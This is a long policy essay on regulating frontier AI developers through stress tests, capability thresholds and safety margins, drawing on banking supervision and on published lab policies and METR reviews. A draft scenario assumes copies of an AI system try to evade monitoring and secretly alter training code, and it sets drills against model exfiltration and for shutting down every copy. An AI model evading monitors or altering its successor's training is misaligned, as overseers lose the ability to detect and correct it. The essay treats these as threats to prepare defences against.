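C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, with the most widely deployed model at 1. Mehta sets a small minimum for R once a model passes a capability threshold, because a powerful model in complete isolation would otherwise score zero.

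Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have tested the model. Each hour is weighted by the tester's independence and access, and counts for less when either is lower. An hour with full access to the model's internals has an access weight of 1.0, while an hour with only the public interface has an access weight of 0.2.

The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

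Mehta works through an invented research agent that about 400 employees use. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its autonomy is about 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85. Its reach is about 0.15 but could be as high as 0.25, because it can write to a system that feeds into the company's products. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, and the high estimates give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The regulator uses the high estimates to give developers a reason to disclose more, so the agent falls into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

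The uncertainty about reach decides the tier in this example. Mehta's explanation, that the developer only partially disclosed which tools the agent can use, isn't quite right. If the developer disclosed enough to settle autonomy at 0.70, ECAR would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵.

The testing hours look like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
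| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

Of the 1,680 testing hours, 588 count, and the strictest tier requires 1,000. The developer could make up the difference with 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access, or with about 1,370 more from its own staff. The agent's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the agent's network, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The developer must also pay for an outside evaluation, which would add to the hours that count. All the thresholds are illustrative.

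Requirements would tighten when progress speeds up. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important developers, along with recent benchmark trends and any models that cross a dangerous-capability threshold. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten. Requirements would relax again in calmer periods, which Mehta thinks would help them survive changes of government. Because the index measures past progress, a model that crossed a threshold could also trigger tighter controls immediately.

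The index might miss the kind of surge it is meant to catch. It scores autonomy relative to the industry's best system, so if every developer's models became twice as autonomous in a year, nobody's score for A would change. Compute may not reveal the surge either, since METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. "Effective" compute could include better algorithms, but the worked example uses the developer's disclosed figure. The benchmark trends and threshold crossings would probably matter more than the formula.

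The proposal also measures models that already exist. To make it a stress test, a regulator could ask for the same calculation for a hypothetical model. Suppose next year's agent has ten times the compute, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 0.25. Its ECAR would be 7.5 × 10²⁶, or 15 times the threshold for the strictest tier. The developer could work out today how many testing hours and which controls the agent would need, and whether it could provide them in time.

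Mehta concedes several problems. Auditors have no accounts against which to check AI capability, as they do for a bank's capital, and investors don't constantly reprice an AI model's risk as they do a bank's. AI changes in weeks or quarters, which leaves supervisors little time to think. If the buffers fail, no equivalent of a central bank can flood the system with money. Developers might also race to reach a capability before the rules tighten, or manipulate the measures. The government could misuse what developers report, for example to force them to work with intelligence services.

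Mehta's most serious admission is that the measures are estimates built on other estimates, so the system could look rigorous and give false assurance. Mehta proposes calibrating them in trial exercises before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, but it means the proposal can't yet support a legal pass mark. The proposal's simplest and perhaps best idea is that a developer who discloses less should face a stricter requirement.

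### A draft scenario for a developer

Here is what a regulator might send to a leading developer on January 1, 2027. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Draft |
|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system does research as well as your best human researchers, including choosing which experiments to run |
| Date | The system is in use inside your company on December 31, 2027 |
| Access | 10,000 copies run at once and can change the code that trains your next model; no customers have access |
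| Defences | Count only safeguards that work by October 1, 2027; assume that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the system and that some copies try to evade monitoring |
| Required evidence | By April 1, a dated plan for every safeguard; by October 1, drills run by an outside team that the regulator chooses |
| Pass mark | The outside team fails to copy the model out in all 20 attempts; you detect at least 18 of 20 secret changes to the training code within an hour; you can stop every copy within 15 minutes |
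| Consequence of failing | No AI system may change your training code without a person approving each change, until you pass a repeat test |

Twelve months would be a severe assumption for someone with Erdil's views, but a fairly ordinary one under the AI Futures Project's November update, in which Lifland, Halstead and others forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The October deadline leaves a three-month safety margin.

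For each safeguard, the regulator can calculate a shortfall, much as it does for capital:

shortfall = lead time + safety margin − time available

A safeguard that takes 18 months has a shortfall of 18 + 3 − 12, or 9 months. The regulator could still let this developer pass if the developer accepted a binding condition not to use such a system before October 2028. "We would wait" would then be an acceptable answer, because the developer could no longer change its mind when a rival caught up. Waiting would also be expensive, which would give the developer a strong reason to find a faster way to build the safeguard.

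The restriction is a better penalty than a fine, which a company might pay to stay ahead. It also reduces the danger directly, because an unsafe system can do less harm if it can't alter its successor without approval. However, people who have to approve thousands of changes a day may start approving them without looking.

The pass mark is less demanding than it seems. If an outside team fails in all 20 attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 failed attempts, all different enough to count separately. Even then, today's attackers can only imitate what a future system might try. Passing the drill therefore can't certify that a company is safe, although the drill can still expose poor protection.

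### Early, never or different

Suppose the system arrives in July 2027. The developer has met every deadline so far, but its safeguards aren't due until October, so for three months it has a dangerous system with incomplete protection. The draft should also require the safeguards to work by October 1 or before the developer first uses such a system, whichever comes first. The regulator should also move the drill for stopping every copy earlier, perhaps to March, because a developer can prepare it fairly quickly and it helps against many kinds of trouble.

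If the system never arrives, usually only part of the money the developer spent preparing for it is wasted. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, of which $70 million went on security and shutdown systems that were worth having for existing models anyway. Preparing for this scenario then cost an extra $30 million. At a one-in-ten chance that the system would arrive, this was worth paying if the safeguards would have prevented at least $300 million in harm had it arrived. The duty should still have an expiry date, so that the company doesn't keep paying for safeguards based on an outdated forecast.

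The most awkward case is a system that arrives in a different form from the one the scenario describes. METR's November results suggest that AI may become very good at running experiments while remaining bad at choosing them. A company could then have people choose the experiments and AI do everything else, which might make its research three times as fast. Because no system would match the company's best researchers, a lawyer could argue that the scenario had never happened. The draft also doesn't clearly cover a company that rents a rival's system.

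Regulators would do better to tie the duty to what the company lets AI do. "Any AI system that can change training code without a person approving each change" covers the brilliant researcher, the fast but unimaginative assistant and the rented system. A regulator can check permissions much more easily than it can judge whether a machine is as good as the best human researchers. The scenario would still describe the original capability so that companies can prepare for it, but the permission would determine when the restrictions apply. The restrictions could still miss a dangerous system that lacks this permission, such as one that gives persuasive but dishonest advice to the people who write the code.

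### Binding duties or exploratory tests

A binding scenario gets attention from people who control budgets. Tarullo expects that if stress tests stopped setting capital requirements, both the Fed and the banks would give them less attention, especially at senior levels. A binding scenario also applies to competitors. A developer that spends a year on safeguards may lose ground to one that doesn't, so even a cautious company might prefer a law that requires both to do the work.

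Yet even in banking, the case that makes binding tests attractive, two people who have overseen regulation at the Fed lean towards separating the tests from capital requirements. Tarullo does so reluctantly, and Barr more firmly. When a test determines how much money a bank can pay its shareholders, the bank will fight to make the test predictable. In December 2024, bank trade groups sued the Fed over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. The Fed agreed to publish them for comment, which Barr thinks will make the tests slower to adapt and easier to game. Barr argues that if the tests no longer set capital requirements, the legal reason for publishing the models and scenarios would disappear.

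Tarullo adds the example of Covid in 2020, when the Fed's stress-testing system was more developed than ever, but the bureaucracy around it seems to have discouraged or delayed its use.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the September reforms that Barr voted against. She has argued that stress tests should not rigidly drive capital levels. American Banker's *Bowman critiques stress tests for volatility, duplicity and opacity* reports that she also favours using several scenarios, but not to raise overall requirements. Banking Dive reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, rejected Barr's plan as poor policy that would abandon the move towards openness.

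Barr would raise the ordinary capital rules to make up for what the test no longer required. He admits this would make requirements less tailored to each bank, so the Fed could still order an individual bank to hold more capital in exceptional cases.

The plan makes sense for banks because they would still have a strong binding minimum without the test. AI developers have no comparable minimum. If an AI regulator made all its scenarios exploratory, a developer could do nothing after discovering that its safeguards would be nine months late.

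A regulator could combine the two approaches. It could require a few general safeguards from the start, such as the ability to stop every copy of a model and protection against theft. More speculative scenarios would be exploratory, but the regulator would have the power to order a particular company to fix a serious weakness they reveal. The regulator could then change those scenarios quickly and use several at once. Companies would challenge the orders in court, but each case would concern evidence about one company rather than a prediction about the whole industry.

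The objection that companies would be paying to prepare for a danger that may never arrive is stronger for AI than for banking. A bank's capital funds loans in the meantime, and its shareholders still own it if no recession comes. A developer that builds a special monitoring system for automated researchers can't get its money back. The usual reply is that companies prepare too little because they don't bear all the losses from a disaster. That justifies requiring some preparation, but not every expensive measure.

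A better response is to make companies pay first for preparations that shorten the time needed to build a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and takes 18 months, but spending $3 million now on design, contracts and recruitment would cut the remaining time to 10 months. The regulator could require the $3 million immediately and the rest only when the danger looked close. If the danger never came, the company would have lost $3 million. This works only if someone can see the danger at least ten months ahead, and forecasters might not be able to, given how much they changed their minds between August and November.

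### Who could impose it

The part of the Dodd-Frank Act that requires the Fed's stress test tells the Fed to evaluate whether banks have enough capital. The Fed's power to make the test binding came instead from its existing authority over capital, including broad discretion under a 1983 law, as the Federal Reserve explains. An AI law that only told an agency to run stress tests on developers could leave the agency without the power to act on the results.

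Mehta would give the main roles in the United States to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Neither can force developers to report incidents or punish them for failing to. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. But the draft scenario concerns a tool meant purely for internal use, and Mehta notes that such tools remain largely outside any formal regime.

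A law to support such a requirement would have to give the regulator access to unreleased models, let it prescribe hypothetical events, and specify what happens to a company that fails. Companies would also need a way to appeal, as banks can by requesting reconsideration within 15 days. The law would probably also need to exempt small developers that could not afford the drills.

Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary system that legislators could later make compulsory. A future government could use the reporting system for surveillance or political pressure, so Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the information and make the whole arrangement lapse unless legislators renew it.

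It is easier to begin with exposed firms such as banks, because their regulators can already demand better recovery plans, which also help against ordinary attacks. But preparation by banks would not stop a developer from losing control of a model, so starting with them would leave the harder part of the problem for later.

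## Capability thresholds when progress may be faster or slower than expected

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish its own rules for dangerous models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on these policies.

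Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. This avoids spending money on dangers that never arrive, but it works only if a company can build its safeguards before its models become dangerous. That depends on how fast the models improve.

### How a threshold policy works

A company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company then tests its models for that ability and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has it.

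Nobody can test this ability directly, because that would mean letting an amateur build a weapon. Testers use substitutes such as exam questions and planning exercises, and a model that does well on those may or may not be dangerous in practice. If companies can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, they usually act as though it has.

OpenAI was in this position in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in the company's policy. The test results had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

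OpenAI told the public very quickly, but it had little time to prepare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the policy's 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the critical level. The policy called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. A company that has to design its safeguards after a warning will need a longer halt than one that designed them a year earlier.

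A safeguard can also have gaps after a company introduces it. Anthropic responded to the danger of biological weapons on time, first releasing models with filters against them in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover those chats until April 2026, eleven months later.

### What five sets of rules require

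OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says that in each field, a model at the "high" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the "critical" level could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has critical levels. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added "tracked" levels below some of them in April 2026, so that assessment and proportionate safeguards begin once a risk becomes significant.

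The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The five compare as follows:

| | Testing intervals | Forecasts of capability | Safety margin | When in doubt | Changing the thresholds |
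|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports in February and August 2026 | An expected doubling of the pace of progress counts, as well as an observed one | No fixed size | The developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low | Anthropic decides, and logs changes publicly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before major releases, with no fixed calendar | No dates; a separate list of risks to research | The high level comes before the critical one | Acts if it can't rule out a level | OpenAI decides, and can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them |
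| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Repeated early-warning tests | No dates | Tracked levels come before some critical ones | Applies some safeguards before a critical level | Google DeepMind decides, and publishes new versions |
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests at points the developer sets; reports on top models updated at least every six months, with exceptions | Must estimate when a model will reach the next tier of risk | Required, but the developer chooses the size | Must act if a risk may soon become unacceptable | Yearly review, with reasons for changes |
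| SB 53 | A report with each new model; by default, a summary of risks from internal use every three months | None required | None required | Left to the developer | Yearly review; must publish changes and reasons within 30 days |

Only the EU Code requires a forecast with dates, and that forecast is the developer's own expectation, which stress testers would call a baseline. A regulator could fairly easily also ask what the developer would do if the model arrived in half the forecast time.

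The Code is also the only one of the five that explicitly requires a safety margin for things like improvements after the assessment. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a developer could choose one that looks generous today but proves too small if progress speeds up.

SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its main policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the framework for being weaker than that policy and having no binding rules on models used inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

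Companies can change their thresholds much more easily than legislators can change a law. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised it three times by the end of May and again in July. In April the company clarified what would count as AI doubling the rate of progress, and in May it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Some of this is sensible, since nobody in 2023 could have described the dangers of 2026 very well. But outsiders then have to work out whether a model is below a threshold only because the company changed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found rules for updates in all twelve company policies, but conditions for halting development plans in only eight.

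The February rewrite also weakened the link between crossing a threshold and the consequences. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments a company would break. That may be right, but a regulator then can't assume that a company will stop when it crosses a threshold, which is a good reason to put the consequences in law.

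### How large the safety margin has to be

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to install a safeguard. In the worst case, a model reaches the threshold the day after a test. Three months pass before the company notices and another six before the safeguard works, so its models improve for nine months without it.

If I is the interval between tests, L is the lead time and d is the doubling time, all in months, capability grows over that period by a factor of

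M = 2^((I + L)/d)

M is also the smallest safe margin. At a doubling time of four months it is 2^(9/4), or about 5. At two months it is 2^(9/2), or about 23.

In the earlier example, a criminal operation needs an AI system that can handle 160-hour tasks. To have a safeguard ready in time, the company should start work on it when its models can handle 34-hour tasks if that length doubles every four months, or 7-hour tasks if it doubles every two. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so a company that wanted to be safe at the faster pace should have started by then.

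| Tests every | Lead time | Margin if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 6 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3 months | 18 months | 8-fold | 38-fold | 1,448-fold |

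More frequent tests help, but once tests are reasonably frequent, most of the remaining delay comes from the lead time. In the bottom row, where a safeguard takes eighteen months and the pace of progress may double, the company has to act when its models are more than a thousand times below the danger level. Threshold policies stop being useful at that distance because a test would reveal almost nothing about the danger.

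The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to test a model. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a similar delay would raise the margin from 4.8-fold to 7.3-fold at a four-month doubling time. METR's task lengths could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a company that defines the danger by real work may need to multiply its margin by a further 2.3.

If progress is slower than expected, a generous margin only costs money, provided that crossing the threshold does no more than start work on the safeguard. Suppose the company acts at 34 hours and the doubling time turns out to be seven months. Its models will take almost sixteen months to reach 160 hours, and the safeguard will be ready about seven months early. If crossing the threshold also stops the company from selling the model, customers lose a useful product that was never close to dangerous. A policy should therefore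 have a low threshold for starting work and a higher one for restricting the model. Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels come fairly close to this.

Anthropic found it hard to use a numerical margin. Its 2023 policy called for a 6-fold safety buffer in effective compute, with tests at least every 4-fold increase. In the worst case, growth between tests would use up all but a factor of 1.5 of the buffer. If effective compute grew 9-fold a year, a figure Anthropic has used as an illustration, that remainder would last about ten weeks.

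In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the 6-fold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods, so it had used rough predictions instead. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which is probably true. But the longer interval raises the margin needed in the table from 4.8-fold to 8-fold, or from 23-fold to 64-fold at the faster pace.

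### Jumps and gains after training

The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but companies train models one at a time, and a new one may be much better than the last. At a four-month doubling time, a model that can suddenly handle tasks three times as long has made more than six months' progress at once, which uses up the entire lead time in the example. A large enough jump between two tests would take a model past both the threshold and the danger level before the company found out.

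So far the overall trend has been fairly smooth. Anthropic gave this as one reason why its missing buffer posed little risk in 2024. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis.

A dangerous ability can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds in 36 percent, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Someone who measured only single steps would see a small improvement, even as attacks on a bank went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. This may partly explain the sudden success of recent models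 in the UK government's simulated attacks.

A regulator can allow for a jump in capability by multiplying the margin by the size of the jump. A 3-fold jump raises the margin in the standard example from 4.8-fold to about 14-fold. But no number of past tests can show that the next model will stay on trend, and the size of the jump is a guess, so including it adds a small stress scenario to the threshold policy.

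A model can also become more dangerous after the company finishes training and testing it, because users may write better instructions, give it new tools or let it try many times. If a model finds a working attack in 20 percent of its attempts, ten independent attempts will produce at least one 89 percent of the time. A test that allows one attempt would therefore badly underestimate what a criminal could do with repeated attempts.

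Testers know that they can underestimate a model's capabilities, but they don't always correct for it. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can retest it when a new technique appears and add restrictions. Once a company releases an open model, it can't take the copies back, so the safety margin has to cover everything that people will later learn to do with the model.

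### Why a finding of low risk expires

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on its models as of July 15. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low, up from "very low" in February.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so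 it was more a check on the company's argument than an independent investigation.

How long a low risk rating remains useful depends on the reason for it. If a bank vault is safe because its door is strong, last year's inspection still gives a fairly good idea of how safe it is. But an inspector who rated the vault safe only because local burglars are incompetent has to keep checking the burglars. A finding that models are too weak to do serious damage needs the same repeated checking, especially since the company is working to make its models more capable.

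The review came out 97 days after the date the report covered. At a four-month doubling time, the length of task that the best models can handle would have grown by about three-quarters in that time. If the next report covers models up to mid-January, that length will have grown 2.8-fold since July. The finding's main premise therefore concerns models that are no longer the best, but this doesn't mean that the finding was wrong or that the danger is 2.8 times as great.

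Under Anthropic's own policy, a developer's argument about misaligned models may at first rely heavily on what the models can't do, but will likely need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and how the models tend to behave as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The METR review suggests that this evidence was not yet strong enough to replace the argument based on what the models can't do. A regulator could require every finding of low risk to include the ability that would invalidate it and the date when the developer expects a model to have it. If the finding will then depend on a safeguard that takes six months to put in place, work on the safeguard has to start at least six months before that date.

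The argument from weakness is also getting harder to test. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had reported a similar problem in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

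Sometimes the best evidence about a model's capabilities comes after its release. METR (2026) found the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field since its release. That lack of reports is reasonable evidence about an old model, but a company has no such record when it has to decide whether to use a new one.

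By November the doubts had grown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for progress to run at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Task length would then double every two months instead of every four, so the threshold is about as severe as the stress scenario discussed earlier.

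METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9, is just below the threshold, but its error range extends well above it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described the company as developing AI "twice as quickly as last year", and that rounding is enough to reach the threshold. The policy uses its own baseline, so METR's estimate and the threshold are not exactly comparable. Still, with an estimate this uncertain, the company's choice of method can determine whether its models have crossed the threshold.

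Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to limit confidently in a forecast even a few months ahead, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. This is a serious problem for thresholds, because their main supposed advantage over scenarios is that they rest on evidence.

### Amodei's compulsory wait

A company can also keep its models from overtaking it by slowing their development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the formula, Amodei wanted to lengthen the doubling time as well as shorten the lead time.

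On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, which Amodei compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this wait itself and is delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

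The wait doesn't depend on the company finding anything dangerous, so it would still help if tests missed an ability. It also gives outside evaluators time to examine a model before it starts changing its successor. For the danger from a model's use in AI research, the company can subtract the wait from the delay in the margin formula, provided that progress continues at the same pace:

| Wait before internal use | Margin if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months |
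|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 14 days | 4.4-fold | 19-fold |
| 60 days | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 90 days | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

A 90-day wait would therefore make a real difference, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would make very little. Neither would help if someone stole the model on the first day.

Critics have mostly asked how much the proposal would delay superintelligence in total. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the wait in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The delay is modest because researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a model of AI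 progress whose forecasts have changed a lot in a few months, but the same reasoning would hold in most such models.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day waits. Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach a critical level, so six waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver should stop.

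Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's proposal a step in the right direction but also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and the US to then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

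This disagreement is mostly about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. A 90-day wait is about right if the missing safeguard needs three months of testing, but if it needs ten years of research, neither a wait of roughly that length nor a threshold with a 5-fold margin will help much. A regulator should at least ask a company which safeguards it could finish during the wait, because if it could finish none, the wait only postpones the danger.

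### Using thresholds and scenarios together

Scenarios let a company prepare early, but they are based on conjecture, whereas thresholds trigger a response later, based on evidence about an actual model. If a threshold misses a dangerous model, the public may be harmed before anyone has built the safeguard, while a scenario about a model that never arrives wastes part of what the company spent on preparing.

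OpenAI's experience with Astra shows what a scenario could have added. Suppose a regulator had told the company in August 2025 to assume it would have a model with critical hacking abilities within a year. OpenAI would have had to decide what safeguards such a model needed, estimate how long they would take and start on the slow ones. Many people would have called the scenario alarmist, and they would have felt vindicated if OpenAI had then ruled out the critical level in 2026.

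But a scenario would have been a poor basis for restricting Astra. A company can reasonably object to limits on its product that are based on a story written a year earlier. A test result is definite enough for the company to dispute and for a court to examine. Relying on test results also allows companies with safe models to carry on.

A regulator could therefore use scenarios to set lead times and thresholds to limit deployment. Rearranging the margin formula gives the longest lead time a company can afford:

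L = d × log₂(M) − I

Suppose the company starts work when AI can complete 34-hour tasks and the danger level is 160 hours, about 2.25 doublings later. With tests every three months and a four-month doubling time, the longest safe lead time is six months. If the regulator's scenario uses a two-month doubling time, the lead time falls to a month and a half, though monthly tests would raise it to three and a half months.

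The regulator would then require the company to show that it could install each safeguard within that time, which it might do through the cheap early preparations described above. Restrictions on the company's models would begin only when a model reached a threshold, or when the company could no longer rule out that one had, and would end when an outside team confirmed that the safeguard worked.

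This arrangement works fairly well whether progress is slower or faster than expected. If progress is slower, the company has paid for preparation but can still sell its models. If progress is faster, a model reaches the threshold before the company is ready, and the company has to hold it back. The lost revenue gives companies a strong incentive to keep their lead times short. The arrangement still depends on tests that detect the ability and on companies that run them honestly.

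Waiting for a test result does not work for safeguards that take years to build. Protecting a model against the best-resourced foreign spies may require new buildings and hardware. With an eighteen-month lead time and quarterly tests, a company needs a 38-fold margin even at the current pace. The regulator must either require these safeguards now, on the basis of a scenario, or accept that a dangerous model might have to sit unused for a year or more while the company catches up. Anthropic seems to agree that this work can't wait for a test result, since its policy includes exploratory research on unprecedented security.

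A bank can't use a developer's thresholds in the same way, because it can't test an unreleased model or decide who gets it. It usually learns of a new capability from an announcement. If open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, criminals could get a model like the Astra of August 2026 sometime between December 2026 and April 2027. A bank that needed six months to prepare and started on the day of OpenAI's announcement would be ready in February, which might be in time or up to two months late. A supervisor could have used a scenario to tell the bank to start before August.

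## How scenarios go out of date

A scenario goes stale when it loses value because the world, the data or the relevant risk has changed. This can happen before a bank has finished preparing, even if the scenario gave it an early start.

Outdated numbers are the easiest problem to spot. If criminals in a scenario pay $500 an attempt and the real price falls to $40, banks are preparing for far too few attacks. The transmission model, which estimates how an attack affects banks, can also go out of date. A regulator might estimate that a break-in stops a bank's payments for a day, and keep that estimate after banks have handed their repairs to AI agents. Or the scenario may focus on the wrong risk, so that banks rehearse break-ins while AI advisers persuade customers to empty their accounts. Correcting an old price takes an afternoon, but refitting a transmission model takes months of research.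 It is hard to notice that a scenario covers the wrong risk, because every figure in it may be accurate.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had a legally binding stress test seven years before the one in 2009. It covered only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans by mid-2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) calls the test a spectacular failure.

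In 1992 Congress created a small regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to make Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus another 30 percent of that amount to cover mismanagement. OFHEO had to base the credit losses on the worst on record in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5 percent of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and took its house-price path from the same region.

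The test took effect in 2002, ten years after the law passed. In a paper in a Fannie Mae series, three prominent economists put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

OFHEO had fitted its model of defaults to loans from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted it while the rule was in force. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, the people who borrowed more were 16 times as likely to default. The old model predicted a two-year default rate of around 0.5 percent in both 2007 and 2008, but the actual rates were about 2.0 and 2.5 percent.

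Frame and colleagues used newer data to rerun the test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45 percent of the loans they guaranteed.

| Version of the model | When the projected loss passes the minimum | Projected loss when the government stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's own, never refitted | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
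| The same model, refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with additions such as local unemployment | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

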